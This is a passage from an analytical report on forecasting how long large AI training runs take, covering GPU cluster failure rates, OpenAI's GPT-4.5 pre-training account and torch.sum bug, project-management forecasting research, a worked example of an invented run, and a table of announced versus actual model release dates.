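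Estimates for the largest clusters range from one failure every 14 minutes to one every half hour, but neither figure was measured on a cluster of that size. Kokolis and colleagues project a mean time between failures of 0.23 hours, or 14 minutes, for 131,072 GPUs at the failure rate of Meta's larger research cluster. *MCCL* considers only network links and estimates just under half an hour. If each of 100,000 links lasts five years on average, one fails every 26 minutes.

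Meta's 100,000-GPU paper gives 18 minutes, describing it in one place as an estimate and in another as production data. This corresponds to 6.4 failures per 1,000 servers a day, nearly three times the rate of the paper's own 32,000-GPU job and almost exactly that of the older research cluster. The paper doesn't explain the difference. At the 32,000-GPU job's rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 50 minutes. With a ten-minute stop for each failure, 80% of the time would then be effective instead of 44%, even without the paper's new recovery method. (Both percentages leave out repeated work.)

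The recovery times have a firmer basis because Meta measured them on 98,000 GPUs. Connecting the GPUs to each other took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs. The first step after a restart could take several minutes, while a normal step took about 20 seconds. A team that moves to a cluster six times as large should therefore expect longer recoveries as well as more failures. Tests at this scale are so expensive that the researchers could not repeat each one enough times to average out random variation.

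### Are failures most common early on?

OpenAI staff recall frequent failures early in GPT-4.5's run, and engineers generally expect new hardware to become more reliable over time. The best long-term evidence predates today's AI clusters. *A large-scale study of failures in high-performance computing systems*, by Schroeder and Gibson, analysed about 23,000 failures on 22 systems at Los Alamos National Laboratory from 1996 to 2005. These systems mostly ran scientific simulations that lasted for months and saved checkpoints every few hours, much like training runs.

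The systems' failure rates followed one of two patterns. In the more common one, failures were frequent at first and fell sharply within a few months, as administrators fixed faults and learned how to run the machines. One or two months of testing had not been enough to find these faults, probably because many appeared only when users ran real programs. In the other pattern, the failure rate rose for nearly 20 months before it began to fall.

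The systems that got worse were all the first of their kind at the laboratory. Administrators were still writing the software to manage them, and users needed time to develop programs large enough to expose the faults. A system of one of these types, installed two years later, came much closer to the usual pattern of early improvement. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on few designs, and the researchers offered it only after seeing the curves.

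If the same holds for AI clusters, a team using a familiar design can expect fewer failures after the first months, but a team using the first large cluster of a new type can't rely on that. A three-month run on such a cluster could fall entirely within a 20-month rise in failures, which would make its first weeks the most reliable.

Reliability can also worsen late in a run. In both of ByteDance's long jobs, ETTR dipped slightly and varied more towards the end. The researchers attribute this to new code for training on long documents, which caused several failures, and to the cluster becoming more prone to faults after prolonged use. The available figures don't separate the two effects. Teams often leave long documents until the later stages, so a failure rate measured early can't reflect faults in the code that handles them.

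The sevenfold swings in the failure rate of Meta's larger research cluster followed no steady trend. Some of the apparent increases came from a new health check that detected faults operators had previously missed. The leading causes of failure also changed between versions of Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Faulty GPU computation fell from the most common cause to the fourth after engineers dealt with specific faults and removed bad machines. GPU memory became the main cause, and failures of devices connected to the servers rose from a negligible share of interruptions to 18%, partly because of a bug in the storage drives' software.

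Hardware can also wear out or have design problems that take years to resolve. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) report that the 18,688 GPUs of Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, needed three rounds of rework in nearly seven years. The GPUs' reliability depended on how well the machine cooled them. In *Analyzing a Lifetime of Failures on a Cray XC40 Supercomputer*, Brown, Mallick and colleagues (2025) found that minor errors on Theta, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, increased over seven years, but that the worst spikes in severe errors coincided with power cuts and file system failures. Theta's main machines had no GPUs, so only the general pattern is likely to apply to GPU clusters.

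### Failures come in clusters

Even when the long-term rate is steady, failures are unevenly spaced. Schroeder and Gibson found that the time between failures followed a Weibull distribution, for which the momentary risk of failure is

$$h(t) = \frac{k}{\lambda}\left(\frac{t}{\lambda}\right)^{k-1}$$

Here $t$ is the time since the last failure, $\lambda$ sets the time scale and $k$ sets the shape. With $k = 1$, the risk of failure is constant, as the Young/Daly formula assumes. For one whole system in its later years, $k$ was 0.78, so the risk ten hours after a failure was 40% lower than one hour after. In the same system's early years, more than 30% of the recorded gaps between failures were zero, meaning that several machines had failed at once.

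Lablup's cluster shows something similar over a few weeks. Its engineers could identify the exact time and machine for ten GPU failures. Five occurred between 20 and 25 October 2025, none in the next two weeks, and five between 9 and 29 November. An estimate based only on the October burst would be one failure every 29 hours, while the average over the whole period was one every 98 hours.

At Los Alamos, failures were also twice as frequent during the busiest hours as during the quietest hours of the night, and nearly twice as frequent on weekdays as on weekends. This was probably because the systems did more work, and more varied work, when more people were using them. A training run keeps its machines equally busy at all hours, so its failure rate may vary less, but engineers still tend to change the code during working hours.

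### From many jobs to one run

The average number of failures per job on a cluster is a poor guide to its largest run. ByteRobust recorded about one incident for every 14 jobs, but the dense run alone had 175. On Meta's larger research cluster, hardware failures affected 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of the total running time, because large jobs use many machines and often run for a long time. Failures per machine-day are a better basis for a forecast because they can be scaled to the size of the run.

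This scaling works reasonably well. Kokolis and colleagues found that MTBF was roughly inversely proportional to the number of GPUs for jobs with more than 32. For a run on 16,384 GPUs, the failure rate on their larger cluster implies an MTBF of 1.8 hours, and the rate on their smaller cluster implies about 5 hours. The actual MTBF for Llama 3.1-405B, which was trained on newer chips, was 3.1 hours.

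The ETTR formula from the same study also agreed fairly well with job records, except for runs with fewer than 64 GPUs. On the larger cluster, runs with more than 1,024 GPUs did better than the formula predicted because they spent less time in the queue than the average job. The comparison used group averages, so it can't show how much a single run might differ from its prediction. One job with 1,024 GPUs failed and went back into the queue 35 times.

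A team can start with an average from other clusters and correct it as its own run produces data. One standard way is to treat the earlier clusters as a small amount of imaginary experience. The seven rates in the table above have a mean of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 2.2. With a gamma distribution, a common choice for uncertain rates, this is equivalent to having seen 2.8 failures in 760 machine-days. After $n$ failures in $E$ thousand machine-days of the new run, the estimated rate is

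$$\text{failures per 1,000 machine-days} = \frac{2.8 + n}{0.76 + E}$$

The invented run's 625 machines accumulate 760 machine-days in about 29 hours, after which the run's own record counts for more than those of all seven earlier clusters together. After a week, it has 85% of the weight. Lablup's 60 machines would need nearly two weeks to reach equal weight, so data from other clusters stay useful for much longer on a small cluster. The formula assumes that the underlying failure rate is constant, so after a major repair or a new version of the code, the team should give older failures less weight or start counting again.

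## Insiders' testimony: how the GPT-4.5 estimate moved

Cluster records contain speeds and failures, but not what the people running a job expected. The best-known account of those expectations is a recorded conversation about training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI published in April 2025. According to *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), an unsigned summary, chief executive Sam Altman spoke with Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side; Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect; and Daniel Selsam, who worked on data efficiency. The three staff members recalled that the ETA started at about two years and fell sharply as engineers fixed problems during the run.

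### Preparation

The project began about two years before the conversation, when OpenAI knew that a large new cluster was coming. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes with quotations, includes a remark that work started "like a year" before the training run.

The team spent part of that year on large trial runs. Hamamoto (2026), in *Behind GPT-4.5*, explains that the team started with a configuration close to GPT-4's that was known to be stable, then added new features one at a time. After each addition, they checked whether the benefit persisted as the model grew, since some improvements shrink or reverse at larger scale. Six to nine months before the launch, another large trial tested how well the model's design suited the hardware.

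None of these trials could fully reproduce the conditions of the final run. No single cluster had enough chips, so OpenAI had to train across several. In a passage quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated excerpts from the recording, Tootoonchian explained that the team couldn't have used exactly the same software as for GPT-4. It had to change how it managed the training state. GPT-4's 95 days were therefore a weak guide to how long the new run would take.

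### From two years to "something tangible"

OpenAI started the run with known problems. One speaker told Altman that the team almost always does this and tries to make progress while solving the problems. Hamamoto said the systems team usually starts far from where it expected to be and doesn't treat this as a warning sign.

Failures were part of the difficulty. The speakers said failure rates on a new generation of hardware are high early in a run and drop significantly later, as engineers learn how the machines behave. Deciphr AI's notes add that planning for the later, steadier conditions can lead to poor availability at the start.

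The run was also slower than predicted. One speaker recalled that after engineers fixed a few of the problems, "we got a big performance boost", and the team's mood changed. The ETA on the team's status tracker had "constantly shifted from, let's say, two years to something tangible".

OpenAI hasn't published the planned duration, but if it was 90 to 120 days, an ETA of two years means that the run was progressing at 12–16% of the planned rate. Low speed probably accounted for much of this, because failures alone would have had to be very frequent. At full speed, the hypothetical 100-day run from the earlier calculations would need a failure about every 25 minutes, instead of every ten hours, to reach a two-year ETA. Low speed also fits the speaker's emphasis on a performance boost. Some of the slowness may have been planned, as it was for BLOOM, whose small starting batches implied a five-year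 run.

The speakers' dates also put a rough upper limit on how long the run took. If the project began two years before the conversation and training started a year later, the run began around April 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) announced the release on 27 February 2025, so pre-training, post-training and testing together took at most about ten months. On these dates, the two-year estimate was more than double the actual time, and average progress over the run was at least 2.4 times the rate when the tracker showed two years. Both dates are approximate, however, and an error of a few months in either would change the result.

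A gain of that size is much larger than the 1.25-fold and 1.58-fold rises in MFU at ByteDance, although the comparison isn't exact. OpenAI's figure would reflect fewer failures as well as faster computation, and the ByteDance jobs may have started in better condition.

OpenAI seems to have forecast the model's quality much better than the date. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said on release day that it had projected GPT-4.5's performance from all its earlier models and that the results matched (Kantrowitz, 2025, *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*). Selsam likewise said that the scaling laws had held up. This fits the earlier evidence that a run can match its predicted loss and still finish late.

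### What kind of evidence this is

The account is first-hand, and the speakers had access to the tracker. But they were recalling the run after it had ended well, and "let's say" suggests a round number. OpenAI hasn't published the successive estimates, so it's impossible to tell whether the ETA fell in one week or over several months.

It also matters how the tracker calculated the ETA. A naive ETA would have kept falling long after a single large repair, while constant shifts in one based on a recent rate would mean that speed or reliability kept changing. The speaker's description fits either case. (The exact wording is a little uncertain too, because the excerpts come from a transcription with errors, such as "test laws" for "test loss".)

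The run succeeded in that OpenAI finished it and released GPT-4.5. But Fortune (2025) reported at the release that the model cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, and that OpenAI hadn't decided whether to keep offering it to developers. Epoch AI estimates that the next major model, GPT-5, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, partly because OpenAI prioritized post-training.

The bigger limitation for forecasting is that the GPT-4.5 account, like most public logs, comes from a run that the team finished. It shows that a run can recover from such an estimate, but we can't use it to work out what share of slow runs recover.

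### The torch.sum bug

The speakers also described a fault that was hard to find. They discussed it separately from the falling ETA, and the problems they described were crashes and incorrect results, not low speed, so it would be a mistake to credit its repair with the performance boost.

The first sign was a crash about once every hundred to thousand steps. One speaker called a crash at that rate "very easy to dismiss", but said the team's discipline was not to tolerate such faults in a run. The engineers also had several other open problems whose symptoms seemed different, so it was natural to look for a separate cause for each.

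They discussed the possible causes and voted on the most likely one. According to Hamamoto, they first suspected their own more complex code. OpenAI had written most of the routines for the run in Triton, a language for programming GPUs, and new custom code is a reasonable place to look for a new fault. The fewest votes went to an error in torch.sum, a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, a widely used software library. Most people would expect someone else to have already found a bug in such a basic function.

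The vote was wrong. An engineer reading the code noticed that OpenAI's run triggered an unusual path in torch.sum that most users probably never reach. On that path, certain patterns of data made the function access memory it shouldn't have. The run used PyTorch's own functions, including torch.sum, only for a few minor operations where speed hardly mattered.

A fault of this kind can produce different symptoms, depending on the address and what is stored there. If the address is outside the memory the program may use, the program crashes. If it's inside, the function may read an unrelated number and return a wrong sum, which later operations then use.

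After they corrected the faulty line, all the outstanding problems disappeared, even though their symptoms had seemed distinct. A list of open problems can therefore be a poor basis for predicting how long repairs will take. Someone who had allowed a week for each symptom would have expected a long series of repairs, when one was enough. What looks like one problem can also turn out to have several causes.

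The time lost to the crashes depends on where in the range the true rate was. OpenAI hasn't published the length of a step, but at 20 seconds, as in Meta's tests on 98,000 GPUs, there would be a crash every 33 minutes at the highest rate and every five and a half hours at the lowest. With the invented run's restart time and checkpoint interval, the bug alone would limit the ETTR to 22% at the highest rate and 84% at the lowest. Nobody could have dismissed a bug that limited the ETTR to 22%, so either the crash rate was nearer the low end of the range or each recovery took much less time than in the invented run.

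### How often a bad sign is a false alarm

During the run, the engineers watched the loss curves and many other statistics for unexpected trends. One speaker compared this to reading tea leaves. Altman asked how often something looked really bad and then turned out to be fine, and the answer was "probably about half the time". The speaker added that a lower share would mean the team wasn't looking closely enough.

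This reasoning is sound, because a team that reacts only to large deviations will have fewer false alarms but will discover real faults later. The estimate of one half covers only the signs that the team noticed, not the faults it missed. In the Cerebras run, 30% of the training passed between the start of the trouble and a visible rise in the loss.

The estimate can help in deciding when to stop. Suppose that stopping to investigate costs $c$ hours, and that the team could instead continue for $d$ hours, after which it would know whether the fault was real. If $p$ is the probability that it's real, continuing costs an average of $p(d + c)$ hours, because a real fault wastes the $d$ hours and the team still has to stop. Stopping at once is better when $c < p(d + c)$, or

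$$d > c\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With $p = 0.5$, the team should stop if waiting for certainty would take longer than the investigation. For example, if an investigation takes six hours and certainty would take a day, the team loses six hours by stopping and an average of 15 by continuing. If only one in ten alarms of a given type is real, the team should continue unless certainty would take more than nine times as long as the investigation, or 54 hours in this example.

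Real decisions are less clear-cut. Engineers can often examine the records or replay a few steps on spare machines while the run continues, which delays the run much less than a full stop would. The probability of a real fault also depends on the sign. A possible memory error that affects the results is more worrying than a brief rise in loss that the team has seen many times before.

A report that a run has stopped also doesn't necessarily mean the run is in trouble. Kantrowitz asked Chen about reports that OpenAI had to start and stop GPT-4.5 a couple of times. Chen replied that stopping, analysing and restarting was common for all the company's foundation models, including GPT-4 and its o-series reasoning models. Chen gave no figures and, speaking on release day, had an obvious interest in making the run sound normal, but the reply is consistent with the many deliberate restarts in ByteDance's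 records.

### Launching with known problems

A team that knows its system isn't ready can launch anyway or delay. The OpenAI speakers described the choice as a balance, with the aim of not delaying the process "unreasonably".

The main reason to launch is that some faults are almost impossible to find in smaller tests. Suppose a bug occurs on average once in every 10 million steps of a single GPU. A trial of 1,000 steps on 1,000 GPUs has only about a 10% chance of triggering it, but on 100,000 GPUs it appears every 100 steps on average. Hamamoto reports Tootoonchian as saying that at OpenAI's scale the team sees kinds of failure that the hardware's manufacturers have never encountered. More months of small tests would do little to expose these faults, and a full-scale test needs the whole cluster, so it is almost a launch in itself.

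Launching early also avoids leaving expensive chips idle. At about $2.50 per GPU-hour, the price in OPT-175B's logbook, 100,000 unused GPUs would cost $6 million a day. The saving is smaller than that, because a team can use a waiting cluster for experiments and a run in poor condition wastes most of the chips' time. The invented run made about 17% of its planned progress during its bad days. If repairs take 30 days whether or not the model is training, launching at once therefore saves only about five days of training. It saves far more if it reveals faults that would otherwise have appeared only after the 30 days of preparation.

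On the other hand, the early work may be useless. If a bug corrupts the model during those 30 days, the team has to throw away the equivalent of five days of full-speed training, which is no worse than having left the chips idle. Corruption does more damage if it continues unnoticed after the run reaches full speed, because a month of lost work is then a full month of training. This is a good reason to accept known problems with speed or restarts more readily than unexplained errors in the results. The torch.sum bug was of the more dangerous kind, even if it rarely caused crashes.

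Delaying the launch also gives engineers more time to fix problems properly than they would have while keeping a fragile run alive, and it lets the team keep changing the model's design. After launch, a design change may mean starting again or adapting a partly trained model, as Marin had to do.

The right choice also depends on how much time is lost to each failure. Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that GPT-4.5 was at the edge of what the company could keep going with its existing software. For the next tenfold increase in scale, his first wish was fault tolerance designed together with the training program, so that staff wouldn't have to worry about keeping a massive run alive. The network, for example, should handle its own faults without stopping the training program. With such a system, launching before every hardware problem is solved would waste less time, but an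 engineer would still have to find a wrong sum.

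## Project studies: how well early progress predicts completion, and how to plan with it

OpenAI's engineers started the GPT-4.5 training run with problems and expected the estimated time to completion to fall as they fixed them, which it did. US defence contractors have often hoped for a similar recovery after a poor start, but their costs seldom recovered. Researchers have studied such forecasts for decades in student assignments, construction, software and weapons programmes. None of the studies below included a training run, so planners have to judge which findings apply to one.

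### Why people's plans are too short

The planning fallacy is the confident belief that one's own project will go to plan, even though most similar projects have run late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses when they would submit. Their best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5. Only 30% submitted by the date they had predicted. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real average delay was longer.

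The students also gave a date for finishing if everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half finished even by then. Their guesses were still informative, since students who predicted a longer time usually took longer (the correlation was 0.77).

In another of the five studies, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would get the work done, 3% about possible obstacles and 1% about problems with past work. *Backward planning*, a later paper, cites evidence of the same optimism in personal and work-related tasks.

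Reminding people of their past completion times did little to correct their optimism. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Students given no special instructions predicted they would finish in 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. Those who first recalled when they had finished similar assignments were almost as optimistic. A third group, who also had to describe how the new assignment could take as long as usual, predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. But their individual predictions were off by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 for the students without instructions, because some were now too late instead of too early.

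Outsiders overestimated the time instead. Other students, who saw the first group's plans, past record or both, predicted 8.5 days for the assignments that took 6.8. An outside forecaster who distrusts a company's date can therefore overcorrect.

A training run continues day and night, unlike a student's work on an assignment, which can be put off. The planning fallacy is therefore more likely to affect the original plan and the time engineers allow for repairs than a projection from the number of tokens processed.

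### Forecasting from similar projects

Reference-class forecasting starts from the outcomes of past projects instead of the details of the new one. The planner collects comparable finished projects, divides each actual duration by its original estimate, and multiplies the new estimate by a ratio from that list:

$$D_p = D_{\text{plan}} \times q_p$$

Here $q_p$ is the ratio that a share $p$ of past projects did not exceed. For a date with an 80% chance of being met, the planner uses the ratio that 80% of past projects did not exceed. The same method works for costs.

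Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned Kahneman and Tversky's idea into a practical method. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) gives the cost overruns of 172 road projects, 46 rail projects and 34 bridges and tunnels, and shows how much to raise an estimate for a 50% or 80% chance of staying within budget. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), planners first used the method in 2004, to adjust a £320 million estimate for a tram line in Edinburgh.

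Just under half of large projects keep to their budget, and 8.5% keep to both budget and schedule, according to Flyvbjerg's co-author Dan Gardner in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023). So fewer than one in five of the projects that kept to their budget also finished on time.

Averages can hide the worst cases. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, compared actual and estimated costs for 4,677 information technology projects. The median ratio was 1.0, but the mean was 1.8 because a few projects cost many times their estimate. Above a ratio of 2, the costs followed a power law with exponent 2.3, which means that

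$$P(\text{ratio} > y \mid \text{ratio} > x) = \left(\frac{x}{y}\right)^{1.3}$$

About 41% of the projects that cost more than twice their estimate would therefore cost more than four times the estimate, and about 41% of those would cost more than eight times the estimate. Under this pattern, a large overrun on a project is a reason to expect its final cost to be higher still. Schedule overruns also followed a power law, though the researchers could examine them for only some of the projects.

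They attribute this to the way the parts of a computer system depend on one another, so that a problem in one can cause problems in others. A computer simulation of this process produced a similar pattern. Training runs are at least as interconnected, but that can also help. For example, one correction to torch.sum removed several apparent faults at once.

The data probably make the projects look better than is typical. Only 29 of the 367 firms that the researchers approached agreed to take part, and the sample, like most public training logs, leaves out abandoned projects.

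Choosing the reference class is also difficult. *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 articles by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), cites average time overruns of 45% for dams and 74% for hydroelectric power. A planner could put a hydroelectric dam in either class, and a ten-year plan would become 14.5 or 17.4 years depending on the choice.

Researchers also disagree about whether the method improves forecasts. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, a study of 107 major projects, reports that the average cost overrun fell from 38% to 5% after the method came into use. *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* concludes that the method does not make estimates more accurate. Other critics cited by Cantarelli and colleagues attribute overruns more to complexity and honest error than to optimism.

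A smaller average overrun is limited evidence of accuracy, because raising the budget automatically shrinks the overrun. A project that costs 138 is 38% over a budget of 100 but only 5% over a budget of 131. As with Buehler's students, the correction can remove the average error while leaving individual forecasts just as far off.

Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of Turkish building projects in which reference-class forecasts were the most accurate early on, but statistical models did better once the design was complete. This supports using past runs for the estimate at launch and later giving more weight to measurements from the run itself.

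The reference class for AI training contains only three documented runs with known durations, which took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long as they would have at full speed. Three runs are enough for a rough check but not for calculating an 80% date.

### Projecting from work done

Earned value management, which grew out of rules that the US Department of Defense set in 1967, measures progress by the planned cost of the work completed so far. This is the project's earned value, and it gives two ratios:

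$$\text{cost ratio} = \frac{\text{earned value}}{\text{actual cost}}, \qquad \text{schedule ratio} = \frac{\text{earned value}}{\text{planned cost of work due by now}}$$

Suppose a $100 million project should have completed $10 million worth of work by now. It has completed $8 million worth and spent $12.5 million. Its schedule ratio is 0.80 and its cost ratio is 0.64. If the cost ratio stays the same, the project will cost $100 million / 0.64, or about $156 million.

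This projection is more useful if the ratio settles early. Christensen and Heise (1993), in *Cost Performance Index Stability*, examined 155 US defence contracts. They called a ratio stable if it stayed within a band 0.2 wide until the end of the contract. 134 contracts were stable from 20% completion and 153 from 50%. The ratio also tended to get worse, so they treated the projected cost as a minimum.

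Their example was the Navy's cancelled A-12 bomber. When the work was 48% complete, the cost ratio was 0.76, and the contractor could have met the budget only by doing the rest at a ratio of 1.22, a 60% improvement in efficiency.

Much of the stability is a result of the arithmetic, as Christensen and Heise acknowledge. The ratio is cumulative, so each new month affects it less. If a contractor does the first half of the work at 0.80 and the second half at 1.00, the final ratio is

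$$\frac{1}{0.5/0.80 + 0.5/1.00} = 0.89$$

The cumulative ratio has moved by only 0.09, although efficiency improved by a quarter. When the researchers calculated the ratio separately for each three-month period, it was stable in just 6% of contracts, even after the halfway point. So a steady cumulative ratio doesn't mean the work is proceeding steadily.

Later writers turned the finding into a stricter rule, that the ratio at 20% completion will be within 0.10 of the final ratio. Petter, Ritschel and White (2015), in *Stability Properties in Department of Defense Contracts*, tested both versions on 209 contracts. At 20% completion, 83% of the contracts were stable by the original definition but only 56% by the stricter one.

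The stricter rule did worse outside defence. Petter and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Kym Henderson and Ofer Zwikael of 45 information technology and construction projects in Britain, Israel and Australia. The ratio often settled only after a project was 80% complete. Even in defence, estimates for long development projects can take much longer to settle. *Analyzing Stability of Estimates at Completion*, an article in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #108*, found that cost projections for such projects stayed within 10% of the final cost only from about 70% completion.

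These defence studies also leave out some of the hardest cases. Petter and colleagues excluded 165 of an initial 822 contracts because the budget had been reset partway through, and they note that nobody can predict which contracts will need a reset.

### Measuring progress in time

The ordinary schedule ratio has a flaw that makes it useless near the end. Once all the work is complete, the earned value equals the whole planned cost, so the ratio is 1 even if the project is years late. Walt Lipke's alternative, earned schedule, is the time at which the plan would have reached the current amount of work. As Lipke, in *Schedule performance impact from rework*, defines it, the time-based ratio is

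$$\text{SPI}(t) = \frac{\text{earned schedule}}{\text{actual time}}$$

Dividing the planned duration by this ratio forecasts the total duration. By day 10, the invented run had processed 200 billion tokens, which should have taken 1.67 days under the plan. The ratio is therefore 0.167, and the forecast for the 100-day plan is 600 days in total, or 590 more. For a plan with constant speed, Lipke's method and the naive ETA are the same calculation.

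Petter and colleagues found that the time-based ratio stabilized later than the cost ratio. By the 0.10 standard, it was stable in 58% of contracts at 20% completion, and the share didn't pass 80% until the contracts were 75% complete.

A simpler formula assumes that the remaining work will go to plan:

$$\text{total duration} = \text{actual time} + \text{planned duration} - \text{earned schedule}$$

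*Stability and accuracy of deterministic project duration forecasting methods* compared methods for construction projects and found a variant of this formula the most accurate and reliable. On day 10 of the invented run, the formula gives 108 days, which is much closer to the eventual 131 than 600 is. It came close only because the repair worked. Otherwise, its forecast would have slipped by more than eight days for every ten that passed.

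### Tokens as units of work

Token counts are a much better basis for projection than progress on construction tasks. Software counts tokens exactly, whereas someone has to judge how much of a wall is finished. Each token also takes about the same amount of computing as long as the model, batch size, document length and machines stay the same. Petter and colleagues found that cost ratios were steadier in production contracts than in development contracts. The middle of a run resembles production, while the first weeks on a new cluster are more like development.

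Start-up faults are the main reason not to copy the defence rule. In the invented run, the rate is constant from day 10, but the time-based ratio doesn't come within 0.10 of its final value until day 43, at about 29% completion. A recent rate works better here because short-period ratios are much steadier in a run that does the same work every day than they were in the defence contracts.

The A-12 test would also have been misleading. To finish by day 120, the invented run needed more than five times its day-10 rate, an increase most contractors would have no hope of achieving. One repair brought its rate to within about 10% of what it needed. ByteDance's long runs also became faster as engineers improved the code, so early performance may not limit training runs the way it often limited defence contracts.

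Token counts misstate progress when a change of recipe makes some tokens take longer than others. If the last 500 billion of 12,000 billion tokens come from long documents and take three times as long each, then when the run reaches them it has done 96% of the tokens but only 88% of the work. The remedy, as in earned value, is to weight each token by its planned time.

Training lost to a rollback is like construction work that an inspector rejects. Warburton (2010), in *The time dependence of CPI and SPI for software projects*, extends the earned-value calculation to include the share of work rejected and the time needed to repair it. A rollback corrects the token count, but until someone notices the fault, the count overstates usable progress. The Cerebras run, for example, seemed 90% complete when its usable progress was about 60%.

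### Planning the 12,000-billion-token run

Evidence from other fields supports two parts of the planning procedure below. Basing the first estimate on past outcomes can make it less optimistic, though the effect on accuracy is disputed, and measured progress becomes a better guide to the finish date as the work proceeds. The rest of the procedure is inferred from how training runs behave, and its probabilities are only illustrative.

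On day 10 of the invented run, 11,800 billion tokens remain and the engineers are about to replace the faulty machines. They estimate speed and lost time separately, with three possible values for each. The table shows the days left for each combination.

| Speed while working | ETTR 93% (25% chance) | ETTR 90% (50% chance) | ETTR 80% (25% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of plan (25% chance) | 111 | 115 | 129 |
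| 90% of plan (50% chance) | 117 | 121 | 137 |
| 75% of plan (25% chance) | 141 | 146 | 164 |

If speed and ETTR are independent, the run has a 56% chance of finishing within 121 days and an 81% chance of finishing within 141. But a faulty machine can both slow the run and interrupt it, so the worst combination is more likely than the 6% that independence implies. The engineers should take the bad values from past runs and cluster records where possible, because the worst cases people imagine can easily be too mild, as they were for Buehler's students.

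The team then adds a reserve for rollbacks, which is simpler to set in tokens because the time needed to repeat them depends on the training speed. A reserve of 3% of the plan, or 360 billion tokens, would cover about three rollbacks as deep as the K2 flagship's worst. It adds about four days, which gives a roughly even chance of finishing by day 135 and an 80% chance by day 155. The ETTR must then exclude rollbacks so that they aren't counted twice. This reserve would not cover a fault like the one at Cerebras. Repeating 30% of the run would take another 37 days, so the team should state that risk separately.

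The team should also list the repairs and other assumptions behind the forecast. These dates assume that the new machines are working by the end of day 10, and each week of delay would add more than five days. They also assume that the team keeps to 12,000 billion tokens and doesn't switch to slower data. Readers can then tell which news should change the date. Replacing the faulty machines on time shouldn't change it, because the forecast already includes that repair.

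The team should decide in advance when to re-estimate, so that it doesn't update only after good news. The first re-estimate could come on day 11, when the team can already judge the run's speed. If the run is at 90% of its planned speed, the gap between the best and worst cases shrinks from 53 days to 19. The failure rate takes longer to judge, so the next estimate could come on day 17, then one every two weeks, with an extra one after any large rollback or change to the training recipe. Saving every forecast would also let the team measure its own errors.

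As an outside check, the ratios from the few documented runs give a total of 110 to 190 days for a run planned at 100 days of full speed. Every combination in the table falls within that range.

### What a wrong date costs

If the predicted finish date is too late, booked chips sit idle after the run ends. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour in OPT-175B's logbook, 5,000 idle chips cost $300,000 a day, and staff assigned to the finished model may have no work ready. Predicting too early a date can be worse, because the booking may end before the run does, and the team then has to pause, pay more for an extension or displace another project.

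The team can use both costs to choose how long to book the chips. Let $a$ be the cost of each day the run continues past the booking, $b$ the cost of each unused day, and $F$ the probability that the run will have finished by a given date. Adding one more day saves $a$ if the run is still going and wastes $b$ if it has finished. The extra day is therefore worthwhile as long as $a(1-F) > bF$, and the best booking ends where

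$$F = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If each day the run goes past the booking costs four times as much as each booked day left unused, the team should book the chips until day 155, the date by which the run has an 80% chance of being finished. This rule is standard in inventory planning, but applying it here is an inference, and the team may be able to extend a real booking only by whole weeks or months.

Safety testers need a different date from the same forecast. Suppose the company expects training to end on day 135, allows 28 days for tests, and announces a launch on day 163. If the run ends on day 155, only eight days remain for testing. The team can avoid this by keeping the full 28 days for tests and moving the launch if training runs late. The testers should also be ready by about day 129, since the run has nearly a one-in-five chance of finishing by then. Until then, they can try their methods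 on earlier checkpoints.

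## The public record: announced dates, pauses and outside forecasts

Engineers can recalculate a training run's finishing date every hour from the token count and the failure log. People outside the company can't see either, so they rely on executives' announcements, which usually give a release date, and on press reports. Several announced release dates slipped in 2025 and 2026, but the companies seldom gave slow training as the reason.

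### Announced dates and what became of them

The table compares the timing that companies announced or journalists reported for six models with what happened. The GPT-5 and Grok 5 entries rest on statements by Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek did not announce dates for Behemoth and R2, so those entries use internal targets that the Wall Street Journal and Reuters reported. The Financial Times later reported why R2 was late. For Astra, an OpenAI model, the dates come from Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) and from Fortune (2026). The table follows the four models from 2025 until January 2026.

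| Model | First date | Revisions | Outcome | Stated or reported cause | Meaning of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | March 2022: three to four months | None | Trained in about 117 days | – | End of training |
| GPT-5 | February 2025: "months" | April 2025: a few more months | Released 7 August 2025 | Parts hard to combine; capacity for expected demand; chance of a better model | Release |
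| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 (internal) | June, then autumn or later | Unreleased in January 2026 | Too little improvement | Release |
| DeepSeek R2 | Early May 2025 (internal) | No new public date | No model of that name by January 2026 | Failed training on Huawei chips | Release |
| Grok 5 | August 2025: by the end of the year | November 2025: first quarter of 2026 | Still in training in January 2026 | Unclear | Release |
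| Astra | None before the delay | 7 August 2026: work slowed; 1 September: "soon" | Released by November 2026 | Possible critical cyber capabilities | Release |

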